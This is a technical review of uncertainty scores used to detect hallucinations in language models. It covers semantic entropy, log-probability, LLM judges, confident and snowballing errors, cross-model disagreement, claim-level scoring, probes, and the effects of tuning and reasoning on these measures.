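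Of 900 answers used to compare judges with human marks, the main annotator considered 499 free of hallucinations. Under a strict prompt, which asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of these 499. Under a prompt that asked about factual errors, it rejected only 76. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 84 under the strict prompt and 54 under the other, so even a strong model may not apply a prompt as the researcher intended. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini and the strict prompt, cutting extra detail from the answers reduced the share of good answers rejected from 53% to 23%.

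Even with better instructions, some connection between answer length and disagreement remains. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Some of this disagreement may be due to the annotator's mistakes, since a second person also agreed with the annotator somewhat less on answers cut off at the length limit.

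These results also limit what we can conclude from the human check by Santilli and colleagues. Their annotators judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using outside knowledge, and the prompt gave their judge much the same task. Close agreement between the annotators and the judge shows that the judge does this task well, but an answer that adds a false detail to the right name could still pass.

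### Choosing the most flattering marks

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far a researcher could improve a score's apparent rank by choosing the marking method after seeing the results. They first ranked 14 scores using the average over several language-model judges. Then, for each score, they picked the marking method and settings that suited it best. The table shows how often some of the scores finished in the top three on question-answering tests.

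| Score | Average of several judges | Most favourable marks |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability of the greedy answer (G-NLL) | 0.375 | **0.688** |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the least certain token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | **0.562** | 0.667 |

When the marking method favoured it, answer length ranked in the top three as often as the best method in the table did with the panel of judges. Even with the panel, answer length ranked in the top three nearly as often as G-NLL. A paper that introduces a new score and also chooses an unusual ROUGE threshold therefore deserves some suspicion.

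Honest researchers face a milder version of the problem, because judges differ from one another and the same judge can mark an answer differently the second time. With a single judge, the measured AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or roughly plus or minus 0.08 at 95% confidence. That is much larger than total log-probability's average lead over discrete semantic entropy in Aichberger and colleagues' tests. Some of the variation cancels out because both scores are evaluated against the same marks, and averaging over many tests reduces it further, but a lead this small on one question set would be very weak evidence that one score is better.

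### Several judges, exact answers and Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues' first proposed remedy is to use several judges, with different models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately with each judge's marks, and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. This is affordable because judges usually write only "yes" or "no", and all the judging in the study cost about $40. But averaging removes only the errors on which judges differ, so a bias they all share, such as marking long answers too harshly, remains in the average.

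Disagreement between judges can also reveal bad questions. The researchers found obvious faults in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions that divided the judges most. The reference answer for one was "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "(Wild) cat". Another asked who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year", without saying which year.

A second remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly. BigCodeBench asks for code that must pass a set of tests, and COLLIE asks for text that obeys given constraints. Neither needs a reference answer or a judge, although success at writing code may not predict success with trivia.

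The researchers also used two tests that don't depend on correctness marks. In the first, they checked whether a score was higher for unanswerable questions than for ordinary ones. In the second, perturbation detection, they shuffled more and more of the words in a passage and checked whether uncertainty about the answer increased.

To combine all these results, they borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each score starts with a rating of 1000. A program repeatedly picks a model, a task and two scores at random, and the score with the higher AUROC wins the game. If the ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for $A$ is

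$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

and the program adds $2(S_A - E_A)$ to $A$'s rating, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Between two scores rated 1000, the winner gains one point and the loser drops one. After 100,000 games the ratings had settled. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games, and a lead of 400 about ten games out of eleven.

Elo ratings can compare scores that researchers tested on only partly overlapping tasks, which an average rank can't easily do. But they ignore the size of each win, so beating another score by 0.001 counts as much as beating it by 0.1. They also depend on which tasks and scores are included. In this study, no score was best at everything. G-NLL did well on code, as did EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal representations vary between samples. Perplexity was above average for instruction-tuned models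 but wasn't the best choice for any task.

### Does dividing by length really hurt?

Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude from these ratios that length normalisation is harmful in practically every setting except perturbation detection, where it helped both perplexity and semantic entropy. They leave the reasons for this exception to future work. Li and colleagues similarly found that their own method lost AUROC when they rebuilt it from per-token log-probabilities.

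The verdict against length normalisation is too broad. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' own question-answering results, length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three 56% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the unnormalised version. The Elo ratings are based on all pairwise wins, not just top-three places, and cover more tasks, which may explain some of the conflict. Vashurin and colleagues found that per-token log-probability worked better than total log-probability for translation and summaries. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* reports that its length-normalised score was the best of all the methods tested on long answers.

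Part of the explanation is probably which quantity the researchers normalised. Dividing by length can keep one long sample from dominating an entropy, but it has no such benefit when a filter scores a single answer. The case against normalisation is therefore stronger for G-NLL and perplexity than for entropies.

The task also matters. Penalising length helps when wrong answers tend to be longer, even if every answer is marked correctly. It did not help in Vashurin and colleagues' translation tests, where length and quality were almost unrelated. They also graded translations with COMET instead of checking for overlap with a one-word reference, which removes one way marking can favour total log-probability.

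Marking bias probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, but few studies report enough detail to tell how much. A researcher can check by having people mark a few hundred answers, including plenty of long ones, and then comparing the scores again, both overall and among answers of similar length. If total log-probability leads with automatic marks but not with human ones, the marking method produced the lead. If it leads with human marks overall but not among answers of similar length, the lead is real but comes from length, and counting tokens might work just as well.

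## What happens when the model is consistently wrong, or when many answers are right?

All three scores would make two kinds of error even if marking were perfect, because each depends on the model's own distribution over answers. If the model gives a false answer a high probability, that answer falls in a large cluster and usually has a good log-probability. If a question has many right answers, the model's probability is spread across them and each one scores badly.

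### How common are confident errors?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing as it. They counted these errors for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as models improve, a filter that relies on disagreement between samples can't detect a growing share of their errors.

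The researchers then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | **0.88** | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | **0.66** |

The definition almost guarantees the result for semantic entropy, because a right answer can at best match the score of an error on which all the samples agree. The same would be true of cluster size.

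Per-token log-probability did little better than guessing in practice, and this result is more informative because the measure could have distinguished between answers even when all the samples agreed. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2. At temperature 0.5, there is about a 40% chance that all 15 samples give the first answer. Log-probability could still distinguish this answer from one with probability 0.99.

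The error rate of unanimous answers depends heavily on the questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half are wrong on some datasets. Pawar and colleagues' results also suggest that unanimous errors are common, although their equivalence test probably inflated the figures.

A model can make a confident error on a question that it otherwise answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then added some text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the greedy answer became wrong. They measured confidence by the first token's probability, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. On all three measures, between 10% and 40% of these errors scored above the confidence threshold that best separated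 right answers from wrong ones.

Simhi and colleagues designed the added text to induce errors, so these figures don't measure how common confident errors are in ordinary use. They do suggest that asking the question without the added text is a partial remedy. This would often give the right answer, whereas resampling the same prompt would probably repeat the error.

### Is uncertainty quantification just clustering?

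Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that mainstream methods are a form of unsupervised clustering. A clustering algorithm groups similar data points, and its internal quality measures show only how tight and well separated the groups are. Semantic entropy likewise measures how concentrated a model's answers are, without checking whether they are correct. The paper extends the argument to methods that compare answers in a graph and, more loosely, to P(True), which it describes as testing whether an answer lies in a high-confidence region of the model's internal representations.

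The researchers also found that these methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain and divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap between semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists. This result comes from one model and one set of science questions, but it is a good reason not to treat the scores as interchangeable.

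The clustering argument doesn't cover perplexity. Chen and colleagues exclude it, saying it performs poorly on free-form answers and citing the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy. That reason is less convincing for total log-probability, which did better on average than the entropies in later tests by Aichberger and colleagues. However, Chen and colleagues' broader objection, that a stable answer is not necessarily true, also applies to log-probabilities.

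One reply is that Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy only for detecting confabulations, not all hallucinations. Chen and colleagues address the related objection that an uncertainty score should reflect what the model believes, even if the belief is false. They answer that a score is no use as a safeguard if it gives high confidence to a falsehood, and that researchers already evaluate these scores against correctness. This is a fair criticism of presenting semantic entropy as a general hallucination filter, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that it detects confabulations.

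Another reply is that consistency predicts correctness on average. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for questions with one right answer. If the model spreads its probability so that no answer gets more than 0.4, the right answer can't get more than 0.4 either. High entropy therefore always limits the probability of the right answer.

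The reverse is true only on average. Suppose a model's leading answer has a probability of at least $\gamma$ on a share $q$ of questions, and let $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ be its average loss, the mean of $-\log p$ for the right answer over all questions. Among the confident answers, the share that are right is at least

$$1 - \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,q}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a model that is confidently wrong gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.05, so its loss on that question is at least 3.0. If the average loss is 0.6 and the model is confident on 80% of questions, at least 1 − 0.6/(3.0 × 0.8) = 75% of its confident answers are right, but up to a quarter could be wrong. If the average loss is 2.4 instead, this lower bound falls to zero. The theorem therefore explains why consistency works for a model that already does well on the questions.

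Chen and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate averages, which therefore hide the most dangerous errors. Tan and colleagues' results support this point, since semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on one kind of error and was useless on the other. But the comparison with clustering is overstated, because a language model's probabilities come from training on text that is often accurate, while arbitrary data points have no particular connection to truth. The probabilities' connection to truth is imperfect, but it is why the filters remove far more wrong answers than right ones.

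Chen and colleagues propose replacing AUROC with a measure of how many errors a filter catches while flagging fewer than one in 1,000 right answers. At that setting, a filter withholds only the answers scored as most uncertain, so a low result could come from missing moderately uncertain errors as well as confident ones. The error rate among the answers scored as least uncertain would measure confident errors more directly. They also recommend checking individual claims against search engines and databases, which would provide the outside evidence that the three scores lack.

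### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A model can also assign high probability to a falsehood because of something it has just written, an effect known as snowballing. For example, if it wrongly writes that a chemist was born in Vienna, it may then name a school in Vienna with high probability, because the school fits the text so far.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) tested whether semantic entropy detects errors that follow from earlier ones. Qwen3 models wrote long answers, and Claude, with access to web search, marked each claim as supported or unsupported. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, and this ratio increased with model size. The effect remained among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so differences in topic difficulty don't fully explain it.

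For all four models tested, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on follow-on errors than on the first error in a run. With the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858).

These numbers don't establish the blindness that Chakrabarti describes, because the comparison includes only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy is even lower on supported claims, it could still separate the two, though probably less well. The paper itself says it is not a head-to-head test of detectors.

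It also compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. After a first error, the model's uncertainty about the next token halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Comparison with a second model may therefore reveal problems that the first model's probabilities no longer show.

### Asking other models

Different models often make different confident errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

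Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use such differences to detect errors. Let $S_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity between a model's own samples, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its samples and those of a group of models. They define

$$\text{AU} = 1 - S_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}.$$

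Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) here means variation in the model's own answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) measures doubt about whether this is the right model to trust, and TU is the total of the two. If one model always answers "Sydney" and the others always answer "Canberra", AU is 0 and TU is 1, provided that different cities have a similarity of 0.

The model's agreement with itself cancels out of the total, which leaves something close to a cluster share computed from the other models' samples.

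The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on ten tasks. TU used two answers from each of the five models and AU used ten answers from one model, so both had the same number of samples. TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions within a conversation and 0.13 on German–English translation. On SimpleQA, TU raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

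The effect on accuracy was smaller. When the filter withheld the worst-scored fifth of the answers, using TU instead of AU raised accuracy on the rest from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same change lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the limited AUROC gains on TruthfulQA and some other tasks to valid answers that are worded differently. Shared misconceptions may be another reason, because models that learned the same falsehood from similar training data will agree on it. They acknowledge that shared data can make disagreement between the models too low. They also found that EU was most useful where the models tended to get the same questions right. If each model knows different things, one can be right while the others disagree with it.

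The helper models don't need to be larger than the one under test. With Mistral 7B, a single helper less than half its size still improved AUROC. Tan and colleagues instead trained a classifier on a second model's internal representations of the answer. Combining it with a similar classifier for the original model raised the average AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 on a question set not used to train either classifier. Unlike Hamidieh and colleagues' method, theirs requires labelled answers and access to the second model's internals.

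### When many answers are right

Disagreement between models, like disagreement between samples, is misleading when a question has several right answers. To isolate this effect, *Why Don't You Know?* introduces 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out information that the model would need to identify the right answer.

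The table gives prediction-rejection ratios averaged over five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The last column mixes single-answer questions with underspecified ones, for which only a request for clarification counted as correct.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
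| Per-token log-probability | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Number of clusters | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | **0.589** | **0.429** | **0.444** |

All four scores did worse when several answers were right, although the models were about as accurate as before. As with the prime numbers below 30, the right answers share the probability. The number of clusters is a different measure from cluster size, but a correct answer's cluster also shrinks as the samples spread over more answers. Answers had similar lengths across the three versions, so length doesn't explain the decline.

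Tomov and colleagues prove that no score based only on the model's distribution over meanings can solve this problem. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. This distribution is perfect if both answers are right and equally common, but if only one is right, the model is uncertain about a fact. The distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it alone is too.

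The paper's abstract reports that existing methods become almost random on such questions, but this result depends on an unusual definition of error. The paper defines error as how far the model's distribution is from a "true" one, estimated by counting how often each answer appears in text alongside the question's subject. When the task is to name one princess in *Frozen*, the counts give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% is never wrong, but its error would be 0.89, higher than the 0.69 for a model that splits evenly between a right and a wrong answer. The impossibility proof is therefore more relevant to hallucination filters than the near-random results.

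### Ambiguous questions can have the opposite effect

An ambiguous question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" has a different right answer for each sport. In the tests in *Why Don't You Know?*, models almost never asked for clarification of ambiguous questions and usually committed to one interpretation instead of spreading their answers across several. Their answers' scores indicated less uncertainty than those of ordinary wrong answers, so a filter would tend to release the answers.

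*MAQA* (2024) found that AUROC fell much more on its own questions with several right answers than on the ambiguous questions of AmbigQA, an earlier test set. Ambiguity had a smaller effect only because the models often failed to show it.

A separate ambiguity detector may help when many answers are right. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. Its trained detectors need examples labelled for ambiguity. The method in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) takes less computation because it looks for possible clarifications of the question instead of sampling answers, but its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was only 0.63.

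### Putting earlier answers in the prompt

One way around Tomov and colleagues' impossibility result is to change the prompt and see how the answer distribution changes. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) ask a question, insert the model's answer into the prompt as "One answer to question Q is…", and ask again. If the model has learned the valid answers, adding one of them to the prompt should not change its probabilities much, but if it hasn't, it may repeat whatever answer the prompt contains.

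They first demonstrated this by repeating an answer many times in the prompt. For the capital of the UK, the probability of "London" was still about 96% after 100 repetitions of "Paris". For Ireland's national instrument, the probability of the right answer, the harp, started at 93.6% but quickly fell to nearly zero as "uilleann pipes" was repeated. When the task was to name any city in the UK, the probability of "London" started at 95.8% and stayed relatively high after repetitions of "Manchester". Each probability is calculated over only the two answers being compared.

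The score is the mutual information between a first answer $y_1$ and a second answer $y_2$:

$$I = \sum_{y_1,y_2} q(y_1,y_2)\log\frac{q(y_1,y_2)}{q_1(y_1)\,q_2(y_2)}.$$

Here $q(y_1,y_2)$ is the probability that the model answers $y_1$ and then, with $y_1$ in the prompt, answers $y_2$. The terms $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the overall probabilities of the first and second answers. Mutual information is zero if the first answer has no effect on the second.

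The next table applies this to two questions with invented probabilities. In both cases, the model initially splits its probability evenly between two answers.

| Question | First option | Its probability at first | After seeing it in the prompt | After seeing the other option | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a main faction in the English Civil War | Royalists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
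| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

For Australia, the pairs Sydney–Sydney and Canberra–Canberra each have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the two mixed pairs have 0.05 each. Independent answers would give every pair a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

$$0.9\log\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1\log\frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37.$$

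Cluster share is 0.5 and semantic entropy is 0.69 for both questions, so neither measure distinguishes them. A filter based on mutual information could release an answer to the first question and withhold one to the second.

With Gemini 1.0 Pro, mutual information performed about as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA and AmbigQA, where most questions have one answer. Both did better than the probability of the greedy answer. The researchers then mixed 842 questions from TriviaQA with 842 requests to name a type of something, such as an object or an animal, for which the model gave varied answers. With a threshold tuned on similar questions, semantic entropy withheld nearly every answer to the high-entropy questions, while mutual information released many of them and made few mistakes.

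This is good evidence that the method avoids rejecting valid answers. It is weaker evidence that the method catches errors on questions with many answers, because the model rarely made errors on the naming tasks. The method also assumes that earlier answers don't affect what a good second answer would be. If a model avoids repeating itself and switches from "Royalists" to "Parliamentarians" 90% of the time, the mutual information is again 0.37, even though both answers are right.

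Iterative prompting can't detect a self-consistent error either. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer, so if the model's first answer is always "Sydney", the score is zero and the filter accepts the wrong answer.

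## Do the scores still work on long answers, tuned models and closed models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from single-fact answers from models whose token probabilities the researchers could read. But people often ask chatbots for several paragraphs, and chatbot models have had further training that changes their probabilities. Some services don't return token probabilities at all.

### One false claim among ten

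Suppose a model writes a 200-token biography with ten claims, nine true and one false. The false claim is a birthplace, a single token to which the model gave a probability of 0.10. All three scores work poorly if we treat the biography as one answer.

The birthplace lowers total log-probability by 2.30. If the other tokens average −0.30 each, they sum to about −60, and ordinary differences in phrasing can easily change that sum by more than 2.30. Per-token log-probability falls by only about 0.01, because the doubtful token is averaged with many easy ones.

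Cluster size fails on long answers because two biographies mean the same only if they agree on every claim. Even if a second sample independently repeats each of ten claims with probability 0.9, it matches all ten only 35% of the time, and samples often mention different facts. Nearly every sample can therefore end up in its own cluster, whether or not the biography contains an error. A single score per biography also means that, if one of the ten claims is false, the filter must either withhold the nine true ones or release the false one.

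Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write 500 biographies each and measured how well various scores correlated with the share of true claims. Per-token probability had a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Semantic entropy, with its sign reversed, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.47. A graded measure of similarity between whole biographies did better, at 0.54 to 0.67, so part of semantic entropy's weakness comes from clustering, which treats two long texts as either matching or not.

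### Scoring each claim separately

The usual solution is to split the answer and score the parts. The simplest method that Bouchard and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. Generate the answer to be checked and ten further samples.
2. Have a language model split the answer into short claims that each state one fact.
3. For each claim and each sample, use an entailment model to estimate the probability that the sample supports the claim.
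4. Average these probabilities over the samples to get the claim's score.
5. Flag or delete the claims that score below a threshold. After deleting claims, have a language model turn the rest back into continuous text.

With $M$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the score of a claim $c$ is

$$\text{support}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, c).$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, this score is the share of samples that state the claim, so it is closely related to cluster share. A sample that doesn't mention the claim lowers the score as much as one that contradicts it, so a true detail that appears in only two of ten biographies scores 0.2. Still, ignoring the samples that don't mention the claim gave worse results for all five models on both datasets. This may be because models are less likely to mention details they are unsure of.

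Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim into a question, sample several answers and compute their semantic entropy. The table compares the two approaches by AUROC, averaged over the five models. The second dataset covers chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each model, the figures use whichever variant of the method did best, so they all slightly overstate performance.

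| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support for each claim | **0.77** | **0.69** |
| Graph that links claims to samples | **0.77** | **0.69** |
| Re-asking about each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Support for each sentence | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Re-asking about each sentence | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Re-asking did badly partly because very small claims make poor questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, including comedian and writer, so samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with larger units that contained several facts.

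Deleting the worst-scored half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the shortened text seems more confident but still contains errors, so flagging claims may be safer than silently removing them.

### Scoring names and dates

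A filter can also score entities, such as names, dates and places, without rewriting the text as claims. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels 18,785 text spans in 157 biographies by GPT-3.5. About 15% of the spans were hallucinated. The paper calls them all entities, though many are ordinary words. Seventeen open models then assigned probabilities to the text. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, using the threshold that gave each score its best F1.

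| Score | AUROC | Flagged entities that were false | False entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability, averaged over the entity's tokens | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| Tokens weighted by relevance (SAR) | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | **0.78** | **38%** | 66% |

Of every 100 entities, about 15 were false. Plain log-probability caught 11 of them but had to flag about 62 entities to do so. CCP got its best result by flagging every entity. A proper name can be improbable because many other names would also fit, so these scores can flag names that are correct.

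Focus sets the score of every word that isn't a keyword to zero, adjusts probabilities for how rare each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens. Part of its lead probably comes from ignoring prepositions and other words that are rarely false. The best F1 for any score was still only around 0.2 on biographies in which fewer than a tenth of the entities were false.

The test also put log-probability at a disadvantage, because the models were scoring text that another model had written. A model's probabilities for its own text may be better at detecting hallucinations. *Enoki* (2026), which extracts facts and verifies them explicitly, achieved an AUROC of 0.80 on the same benchmark. This is barely higher than the AUROC of Focus, but its average precision was 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus.

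### Comparison with trained probes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, scored models on their own answers. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each entity as supported or not. For perplexity and token entropy, they used the value of the least certain token in the entity instead of an average. For semantic entropy, they cut the text just before the entity, had the model continue it ten times and clustered the continuations.

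They compared these scores with probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal representations at each token. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while a LoRA probe also trains a small set of extra weights inside it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Score | Long factual answers (LongFact) | Medical answers (HealthBench) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
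| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | **0.90** | **0.91** | **0.98** | **0.88** |

The three untrained scores were equally good on LongFact by AUROC, but they differed at a strict threshold. When each could wrongly flag only 10% of the true entities, semantic entropy caught 39% of the false ones and perplexity caught 30%. The LoRA probe caught 72%.

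The trivia results make every method look better because the researchers kept only questions on which five answers were all right or all wrong. The probes also had an advantage because they learned from labels produced in the same way as the test labels. In a check with planted mistakes, the labelling process missed about a fifth of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities. But the gap on long answers is probably too large for these labelling issues to explain all of it.

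Probes require open weights and thousands of labelled answers, including long ones. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Scoring by entity also misses errors where the names are all real but the stated relationship between them is false.

### How tuning sharpens the distribution

In the first stage of training, a model does best by matching how often each continuation appears in the text. Later stages have other aims. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. A common form of reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving too far from its original distribution $\pi_0$. Its ideal result is

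$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first earns one more point of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first answer's probability rises to 0.92. If raters preferred it only for its style, the extra confidence has nothing to do with truth.

A model can lose calibration in this way and still rank its answers well. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and scored each answer by the probability of the chosen option's letter. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But AUROC rose strongly with accuracy, from 0.52 for Falcon 7B (29% of questions right)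 to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo (87%). Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a useful threshold for withholding answers.

This shows that chat models' probabilities contain useful information, but not that tuning preserves the ranking, because the study didn't compare each model with its untuned version. Option letters are also an easy case for log-probability. In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, the greedy answer's total log-probability had a somewhat lower AUROC on full sentences from tuned models than from base models.

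Sharpening should harm cluster size more than log-probability. Suppose tuning cubes the odds in favour of a model's leading answer over its only rival. Leading answers with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 then rise to about 0.985 and 0.999. Log-probability still ranks them in the same order. But the chance that ten samples all agree rises from 11% to 86% for the first answer and from 35% to 99% for the second, so both usually get the maximum cluster size.

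### When tuned models' samples become alike

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often all ten sampled answers to a TruthfulQA question fell into a single cluster. For Qwen3 14B, the rate rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the tuned model. The effect varied widely between models, and the tuned rates were only 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. In one series of models, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, then to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

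These rates don't measure lost information directly, because samples should also agree when the model knows the answer. More uniform phrasing would raise the rate too, since the main equivalence test compared pairs of neighbouring words. The rate depended heavily on the test used. On the full set of 790 questions, 40% had a single cluster by word overlap and 79% by embedding similarity, which often merges answers with different facts.

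Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 on questions with a single cluster, where cluster size and semantic entropy are no better than guessing. It reached only 0.52 on TruthfulQA as a whole, so it was a poor substitute for those two scores. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions with a single cluster only from 40% to 38%.

Another option is to train the model to vary its answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD were identical in all ten samples. They tried training the model on several differently worded versions of each correct answer and, separately, using DPO to make it prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of near-copies.

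The next table averages their published results over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The AUROCs are for semantic entropy on three question sets.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.74 | 55% |
| Varied wordings | 0.75 | 58% |
| DPO for varied lists | 0.75 | **66%** |
| Varied wordings, then DPO | **0.76** | 58% |

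Ordinary fine-tuning also produced about half of the best method's gain, so variety doesn't explain all of it. The best method made the models wrong more often on TriviaQA, which could easily outweigh a slightly better filter. DPO alone looks like the better compromise.

Training on different wordings of a correct answer helps to expose wrong ones, possibly because a model that has learned a fact can express it in many ways, while one that hasn't may give a different answer when the opening words change. The researchers also report that semantic entropy from a fine-tuned model can predict errors in the original model's answers. An operator could therefore avoid the loss of accuracy from fine-tuning by using the original model to answer users and the fine-tuned copy to generate the samples.

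### Reasoning models

Log-probability has a further problem with models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain whether it is right or wrong. In Althoubi's tests, answers whose tokens had a higher log-probability were more likely to be wrong in all four reasoning models, including Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched on, but more likely to be right in three of the four non-reasoning models. Entropy over the sampled final answers worked well for all the models, with average AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88.

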